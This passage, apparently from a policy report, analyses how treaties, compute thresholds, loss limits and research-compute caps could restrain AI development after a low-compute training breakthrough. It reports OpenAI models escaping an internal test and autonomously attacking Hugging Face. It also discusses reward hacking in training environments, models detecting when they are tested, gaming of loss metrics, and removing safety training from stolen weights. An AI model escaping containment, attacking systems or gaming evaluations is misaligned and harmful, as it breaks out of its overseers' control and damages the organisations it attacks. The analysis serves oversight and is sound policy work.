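Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, as defectors were with the Soviet biological weapons program. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. It includes no cash rewards, partly because paying people to inform on their own country might put governments off. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers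 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A case against a few people in an office would produce no such penalties to share, so a government would have to fund the reward.

The number of potential informants matters more than the reward. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. Suppose each person in a forbidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 94% with 287 people but only 5% with five, so a small team's violation is much harder to detect this way.

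### Former weapons scientists and the cost to researchers

The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, is a gentler precedent for Article IX. Scher and colleagues take it as support for tracking experts' jobs and for offering them incentives as well as threats. Many AI researchers would lose their work under the treaty, and without these measures some might join a covert project.

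The precedent is encouraging because the feared exodus of Soviet scientists never came, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the grants. The scientists also came from known institutes and were often in desperate need of money, whereas AI companies have offered some of their researchers fortunes. Even so, paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, which is not much for governments that believe they are preventing a catastrophe. The payments would do nothing about people who learned the method later.

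The monitoring would be seriously intrusive. The version of Article IX on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment, and both versions apply to people whose earlier work was legal at the time. Scher's longer list of options includes search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors. He warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher would sponsor work to improve lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend that because the technology could be abused.

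A low-compute advance would make the civil-liberties problem worse. More people would have the skill and equipment to commit a violation, so officials would have a reason to watch more people, nearly all of them innocent. Whistleblower channels are the least intrusive of these tools, since they don't require anyone to monitor researchers.

A ban could also slow the search for new methods, even if it caught few violators. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute requirement would fall by about 1.2× a year instead of sixfold, and a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of the sixteen-chip cluster in about 35 years instead of three and a half. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would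 pursue the most promising ideas first and AI could do some of the missing work. It also holds only until someone finds and spreads a low-compute method.

### What the layers add up to

Several weak layers of detection can still be useful together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others. All six miss it with probability 0.7^6, or about 12%, so at least one detects it about 88% of the time. If a low-compute advance cuts the three hardware layers' chances to 5% each, the probability that all six miss rises to 0.95^3 × 0.7^3, or about 29%, and the chance of detection falls to about 71%.

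That result looks surprisingly good because the calculation leaves the three human layers at full strength. Baker and colleagues doubt that those layers would reliably detect small-scale use of an advanced model, because so few people need to take part. If all six layers fell to 5%, the combined chance of detection would be only 26%.

In practice, layers also tend to fail together. A cluster that nobody knows about has no tap or sensor, and a loyal team defeats both interviews and whistleblower programs. Suppose half of all violators are careless, with a 55% chance of detection at each layer, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average chance per layer is still 30%, but six layers detect only 63% of violations instead of 88%. They catch almost all the careless violators but only about a quarter of the careful ones, who are probably more dangerous.

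Dependence between layers can also help inspectors. Someone who hides a data center underground needs builders, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues reasonably count this as a strength of using human and technical evidence together. But a group with two servers doesn't need builders, so inspectors wouldn't have this source of evidence.

False alarms limit how sensitive each layer can be. Suppose ten of 10,000 small clusters are illegal, and each layer wrongly flags 1% of the legal ones. Officials can investigate every cluster that any layer flags, or wait until two layers flag the same one.

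| | Violations detected before the advance | Violations detected after it | Innocent clusters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigate after one signal** | 88% | 71% | 585 |
| **Investigate after two** | 58% | 28% | 15 |

After the advance, officials using the first rule would investigate more than 80 innocent owners for each violator they found. With the second rule, they would leave most innocent owners alone but miss nearly three-quarters of the violations. As long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, there are few enough suspicious sites that the authorities can follow up weak evidence. They could not do that if they had to consider every office with two servers. A false alarm can also be dangerous between rival governments, since the draft treaty allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

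Ansari reports that software that reads measurements such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it.

### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible:

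- continued algorithmic progress
- new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous when people run them for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can keep itself running without human help

All five leave behind knowledge or software that people can copy. Barnett considers even the loss of control over chips less permanent. Governments that had lost track of their hardware could start finding it again, at great expense, but they could not make everyone forget a training method. The ratings are his judgment, and he works for MIRI, which wants a halt. Still, the history of centrifuge designs and encryption supports his view.

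Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it, or a modified version of it, could cause catastrophic harm or help build another model that could. A developer could delete such a model, but Barnett calls verifying the deletion an unsolved problem. A large training run spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and engineers save more copies as it proceeds. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that wiped every known copy could not prove to a rival government that none remained. Even complete logs might not help, because someone could extract the weights through electrical or other physical signals from the hardware, and the developer would be in the best position to do it.

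Governments would therefore do better to prevent the training, which is also easier at present. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Preventing all use of a finished model would mean finding every small cluster that could run it, while a government policing training can concentrate on large clusters.

A low-compute advance would remove this difference, because training and running the model would both fit on hardware that nobody monitors. Barnett accepts that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor could train a dangerous model. He wants governments to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing monitoring equipment, since nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance. These measures are sensible if dangerous models still need large clusters,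 but most of them would lose their value otherwise.

### How many copies a violator can run

A group that can train a dangerous model on sixteen chips can't use it on an enormous scale with those chips alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights needs thirteen of them. The cluster could therefore hold only one copy, though that copy could work on many tasks at once. If it could handle 100, then 10,000 tasks would take 1,600 chips and a million would take 160,000, which is more than Scher and colleagues think anyone could easily hide.

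How much protection this gives depends on the danger. Someone who wants help designing one pathogen may need a model for only a few tasks and can wait for the answers. A government that wants a million AI workers for research or cyberattacks needs enough hardware to be visible, even if it trained the model in secret. Some models may also become dangerous only when they use a lot of computation on each problem. Barnett notes that such use might be possible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor.

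Inspectors could try to control that use by checking the questions and answers processed in large data centers, or by letting chips run only approved models. Companies already screen for some prohibited requests, but proving to a foreign government that the screening is complete would be much harder. Users may also disguise a request, and a group could still run a few copies on its own chips. Better methods also keep reducing the computation needed to run models. If the computation in this example fell tenfold, a million tasks would need only 16,000 chips. The need for chips therefore limits the scale of an attack for a time but does not prevent a small one.

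Writing about verification in general, Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that governments probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Monitoring the most advanced models would instead provide time to prepare the defenses that Pilz and colleagues recommend.

### When AI does the research

Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers can reveal a covert project because it needs skilled people. If AI systems can do most of the research, a government can leave well-known experts in their old jobs, where interviewers will find nothing wrong, and give the forbidden work to a model. Employment records would show no suspicious departures. A handful of trusted staff would keep the machines running, so few people could become whistleblowers. Scher concludes that a covert project now needs both experts and compute, but would need only compute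 once AI can do most of the research.

That would make inspectors rely more on chips just as a low-compute advance made chips less informative. Monitoring chips would still help if a group needed many AI researchers, since running a thousand takes more hardware than running one, and their experiments need hardware too. A group with sixteen chips would have to divide them between running its AI researchers and testing their ideas. This would slow its search for a new method, but would not slow its use of a method it had already downloaded.

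AI could also help the inspectors, since software can review far more code than human auditors can, and monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than following a person. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could train models to refuse forbidden research and report anyone who asks for it. A covert group with its own copy of the weights could try to remove that behavior with further training, which is how researchers undid Llama 2 Chat's safety training.

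## Licensing, reporting and access rules without a compute threshold

Someone who finds a low-compute method may have no reason to hide it. Most AI research takes place in registered companies that pay taxes and respond to regulators, so governments can regulate it through ordinary law, without spies or challenge inspections. A law can require developers to report what they build, admit outside testers, or withhold a model that fails a test. But it must first specify which developers it covers, and the main AI laws do this with compute thresholds, measured in FLOP.

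### What a compute threshold does in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, work to reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

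California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials less discretion. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it excludes models trained with less, however capable they are. A state agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Both states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

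Before training starts, a developer has no model to test but knows roughly how much compute the training will use. Epoch AI adds that officials can audit the figure afterward and compare it between companies. A compute threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, so it doesn't need to measure danger exactly.

### How a capable model stays under the line

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI describes how later methods weakened that link. OpenAI probably built its first reasoning model, o1, by giving GPT-4o extra training that used less than a tenth of its pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. Part of the gain came from running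 the model for longer on each question.

A model's regulatory compute total leaves out some of the compute used to develop it. Regulators usually count the compute used to train a distilled model, but not the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Generating text with one model to train another counts under the EU AI Act but did not count under the 2023 US executive order. Epoch AI found that current rules also don't count reward models, which grade another model's answers during post-training. Giving a model a web browser and a place to run code also lets it do much more without any additional training compute.

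Legislators could lower the compute threshold every year or two to account for better pretraining, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Adjusting it for the other methods is harder, because they add different amounts of capability per FLOP and nobody has measured well how they combine.

### The incident at Hugging Face

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended a threshold of 10^25 for a federal law. The law would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI R&D. These companies would have to get an independent evaluator to publicly review their risk reports, and the government could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

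When Sam McCandlish discussed Anthropic's training compute in December, he said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, 凤凰网 reports. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test.

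If McCandlish is right, models that could break into another company took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But he says Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so OpenAI or California officials would need to confirm the claim.

A lower compute threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside the definition, however much compute the model had used.

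EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the main objection to the lower threshold. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on November 30 that it would burden small developers and help rich ones, and that it was about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute four days later showed that the gap is much smaller than that for at least one leading company. Anthropic's June version would also spare small developers, because it applies only to big companies.

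The lower threshold would also soon be outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

### Regulating the company or the capability

Under entity-based regulation, a company's duties depend on its own size, whatever the size of its models. Officials don't have to decide which compute to count, and the rules can cover unreleased models and research as well as products. The two state laws are only partly entity-based, because a company's revenue matters only if it first meets the compute test.

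Revenue is a poor guide to a company's technical ability. A Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which probably earned far less than $500 million when it released R1. Anthropic presumably proposed a test based on research spending as well because it would cover companies that have investors but few customers. A small firm with a very good idea would still fall below both thresholds.

A law could instead apply to any model that passes certain tests, such as giving useful help with a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. This is the most direct trigger and the only one that doesn't depend on how the model was developed. But if only large developers have to test, the law still depends on size, and if everyone has to, thousands of harmless projects will pay for tests they don't need. Testing also comes after training, when a dangerous model would already exist.

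A rule could also apply to a developer once AI does a large part of its research. This would address the worry that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That evidence will vary with the measure used, because AI might write nearly all of a company's code while raising its rate of progress by much less. The rule would also miss a method that a person devised without AI.

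### A limit based on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed deciding when developers should slow down by having companies track how well their models predict text, regardless of how much compute they used.

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As its predictions improve, p rises and the loss falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. With the natural logarithm, which is the usual choice, a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the same average uncertainty as in a coin toss.

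Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732, 机器之心 reports. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

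Models may reach the window soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

Loss has an advantage over compute when ideas drive progress, because a model that reaches 0.70 hits the limit whether it got there through a clever method or a hundred thousand chips. A METR employee, speaking personally, made a similar point in a reaction quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Loss can also be measured before post-training begins, and it doesn't top out as benchmarks do.

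Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 12 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks better even though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of that difference, if both companies used the same test passage.

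### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as the basis for a limit. 机器之心 describes these drawbacks in detail.

His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The figures for four OpenAI models show this. The capability scores come from Anthropic's index.

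| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also highlights the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

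Kaplan's second point is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It might change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they wouldn't object. By contrast, making a finished model score worse on tests of ability means either selling a worse product or lying. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the absurd example of a model that could never write the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch tricks that crude, but expect honest disagreement about subtler ones.

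The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach the model to maximize points instead of doing what people want. He also presents some evidence that stronger pretraining reduces misbehavior. Four models went through the same post-training, and the misbehavior score in an automated audit fell steadily from 3.19 for the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2.

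The first two objections are strong. The third is based on four models from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely of them to detect that it was being tested. Better pretraining also has a drawback, since it lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which was Pachocki's original worry.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general ability, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research and how much people still take part. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. A company would also wait some days before using a new model for its own research. This combination is harder to game than any single number. It also isn't obviously self-serving, because Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4,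 so a limit on that index might stop Anthropic first. But someone has to decide what happens when the measures conflict, and a company near a limit will favor whichever measure it passes.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that, under a loss limit, companies could keep inventing better methods without using them. These methods would accumulate, and a leak or theft would help every other developer at once. If the limit ended or one company broke it, all of the accumulated methods could go into the next model. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than nothing, but they would much prefer one that also restrained the research.

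### A cap on research compute

Another plan from the AI Futures Project, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), aims to restrain the research. It would have AI companies disclose how they use all their compute and then devote much less of it to making models more capable.

A company would first log every job on its chips, including the owner, chip type, hours and data. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by purpose. Experiments on new methods, preparing training data, training itself and running AI assistants that help with any of these would all count as capabilities research. Serving customers and safety work that has little effect on capability would not. The company would publish the share of its compute that goes to each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with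 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers.

They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They expect a year to be too little unless governments use it to agree on something lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

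Tadepalli's model of research, in which progress depends on labor and compute, offers a crude check on the one-year delay. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves 23% of the research compute. With the same labor, progress would slow to 0.23^0.45, or about half, of its former rate. But the AI assistants' compute also counts toward the cap. If AI did all the labor, and that labor shrank in proportion to compute, progress would slow to 23% of its former rate. Either figure makes a one-year delay believable, although the model is simple and companies would drop their least valuable experiments first.

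A cap on total research compute can work where a limit on single training runs does not. A company with 100,000 H100s, at the 40% efficiency assumed for the sixteen-chip cluster, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If 64% of that goes to research, the company could do eighty runs of just under 10^25 FLOP without crossing the European threshold, but a cap on the total would count them all. Kaplan thinks developers may be able to stay at the frontier without ever passing 10^26 FLOP in one run, but will still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which a cap on the total could restrict.

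A compute cap has much less effect if the important experiments are small. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out a definition for such a cap and treats work that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible for slowing a large company, but it exempts the experiments most likely to lead to a low-compute method. Even under a 15% cap, the company in the example would keep the equivalent of 15,000 H100s, although eight were enough for many of the innovations Barnett studied.

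Auditors would also have to trust the sorting. In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that its basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies are determined to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. They suggest putting the disclosures first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, where the law would punish false ones, and later in financial reports.

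### A ten-person firm

Suppose a firm of ten people, with $3 million in revenue and sixteen H100s, finds a training method that works. Without trying to evade any rules, it trains a model for a year, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model can break into most company networks.

| Rule | Does it reach the firm? |
|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, 10^25** | Not automatically, because the run is a fiftieth of the threshold. The Commission could add the model if it learned what the model can do |
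| **SB 53 and RAISE, 10^26** | No. The run is a five-hundredth of the threshold |
| **Anthropic's June proposal** | No. The firm is too small by every measure |
| **Revenue or research spending alone** | No |
| **Tested capabilities** | Yes, if the law makes firms of this size test, or someone else does |
| **AI's share of research** | Possibly, along with most other software start-ups |
| **Pretraining loss** | Only if the firm has joined the agreement |
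| **Cap on research compute** | No, if the cap covers only leading companies |

The European law works best of those in force. Under official guidance, a model that can generate text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP usually counts as general-purpose, so the firm would probably have to give the regulator's office technical documentation once it put the model on the European market. The documentation wouldn't reveal the danger, but it would at least bring the firm to an official's attention.

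Only the capability test addresses the actual problem, and a law could apply it without testing every start-up. The law could require anyone who sees certain results to report them, whatever the developer's size, much as all doctors must report some diseases. It could also put the duty on websites that distribute models and companies that rent out chips, since they are fewer and easier to find than developers. Neither duty would help if a firm ran no tests and used its own hardware. But a firm with a product to sell has good reason to find out what its model can do and publicize it, so it is easier to regulate than a developer working in secret.

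A big company might well buy the firm. All the rules based on company size would then immediately apply to the method, but they would not cover an employee who left before the sale.

### People inside the companies

A new training method is still most likely to appear at a large developer, and the developer's employees are best placed to notice it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. These rules apply only to developers above the compute threshold, so an employee of the ten-person firm would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

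Incident reports also depend on the developer knowing about the incident. Hugging Face raised the alarm when it was attacked, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source only days later. It would therefore be useful to also require victims to report attacks that seem to come from AI. This requirement would apply regardless of who built the model or how many chips they used, although it could only help after the first attack.

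Outside evaluators can find problems earlier if they have enough access. METR's visit to Anthropic shows the limits of access on a company's terms, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models, according to 机器之心. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among his proposed principles, along with required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit on self-improvement.

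An evaluator who sat in on research meetings might be the first outsider to learn that a dangerous capability no longer needed much compute. An annual audit of the company's paperwork would probably miss it. The evaluator's options at that point are less settled, because a published warning might tell other developers what to look for, and a private one is useful only if some agency has the power to act on it. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a release, which is different from keeping a method inside the company.

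The proposed wait before a company uses a new model in its own research would give evaluators some time. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would try a delay of 14 days. That is enough time to run existing tests but probably too little to design new ones for an unexpected ability.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also release a model in stages, so that people who need to prepare get it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

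Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so it helps to look first. After a defender finds one, the software's maker has to write, test and release a fix, and then people have to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, so anyone who delays installing the fix is in more danger than before its release. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, a quarter are still open to attack after two months, and fewer than 1% after seven.

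Project Glasswing gave its members a head start of about two months before June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not get everything the defenders had been using. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. The useful head start was therefore probably between two and seven months. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment may need years to fix their systems. Organizations outside the program got no early use of the model, though they benefited when their suppliers fixed flaws.

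Delay helps less against a pathogen, because the human body can't be patched like software. Governments could still use the time to extend DNA screening, watch for unusual outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment, all of which Anthropic recommends, but most of this work takes longer than two months.

Staged access works only while the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls. The developer can then choose its users, monitor their requests, and cut off anyone who abuses the model. Publishing the weights gives them to attackers and defenders on the same day, and the developer can't take them back or stop people from training the safeguards away. If someone steals the weights, defenders lose their head start just as completely, and they may not know it.

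The ten-person firm could run a small version of Project Glasswing by letting a few software companies use its model over the internet before selling it to anyone else. It would have to keep its method secret as well as its weights, because the method is as valuable as the model. If the firm published only the method, another group with sixteen H100s could repeat the training in about a year, and a company with 1,600 could do it in under four days.
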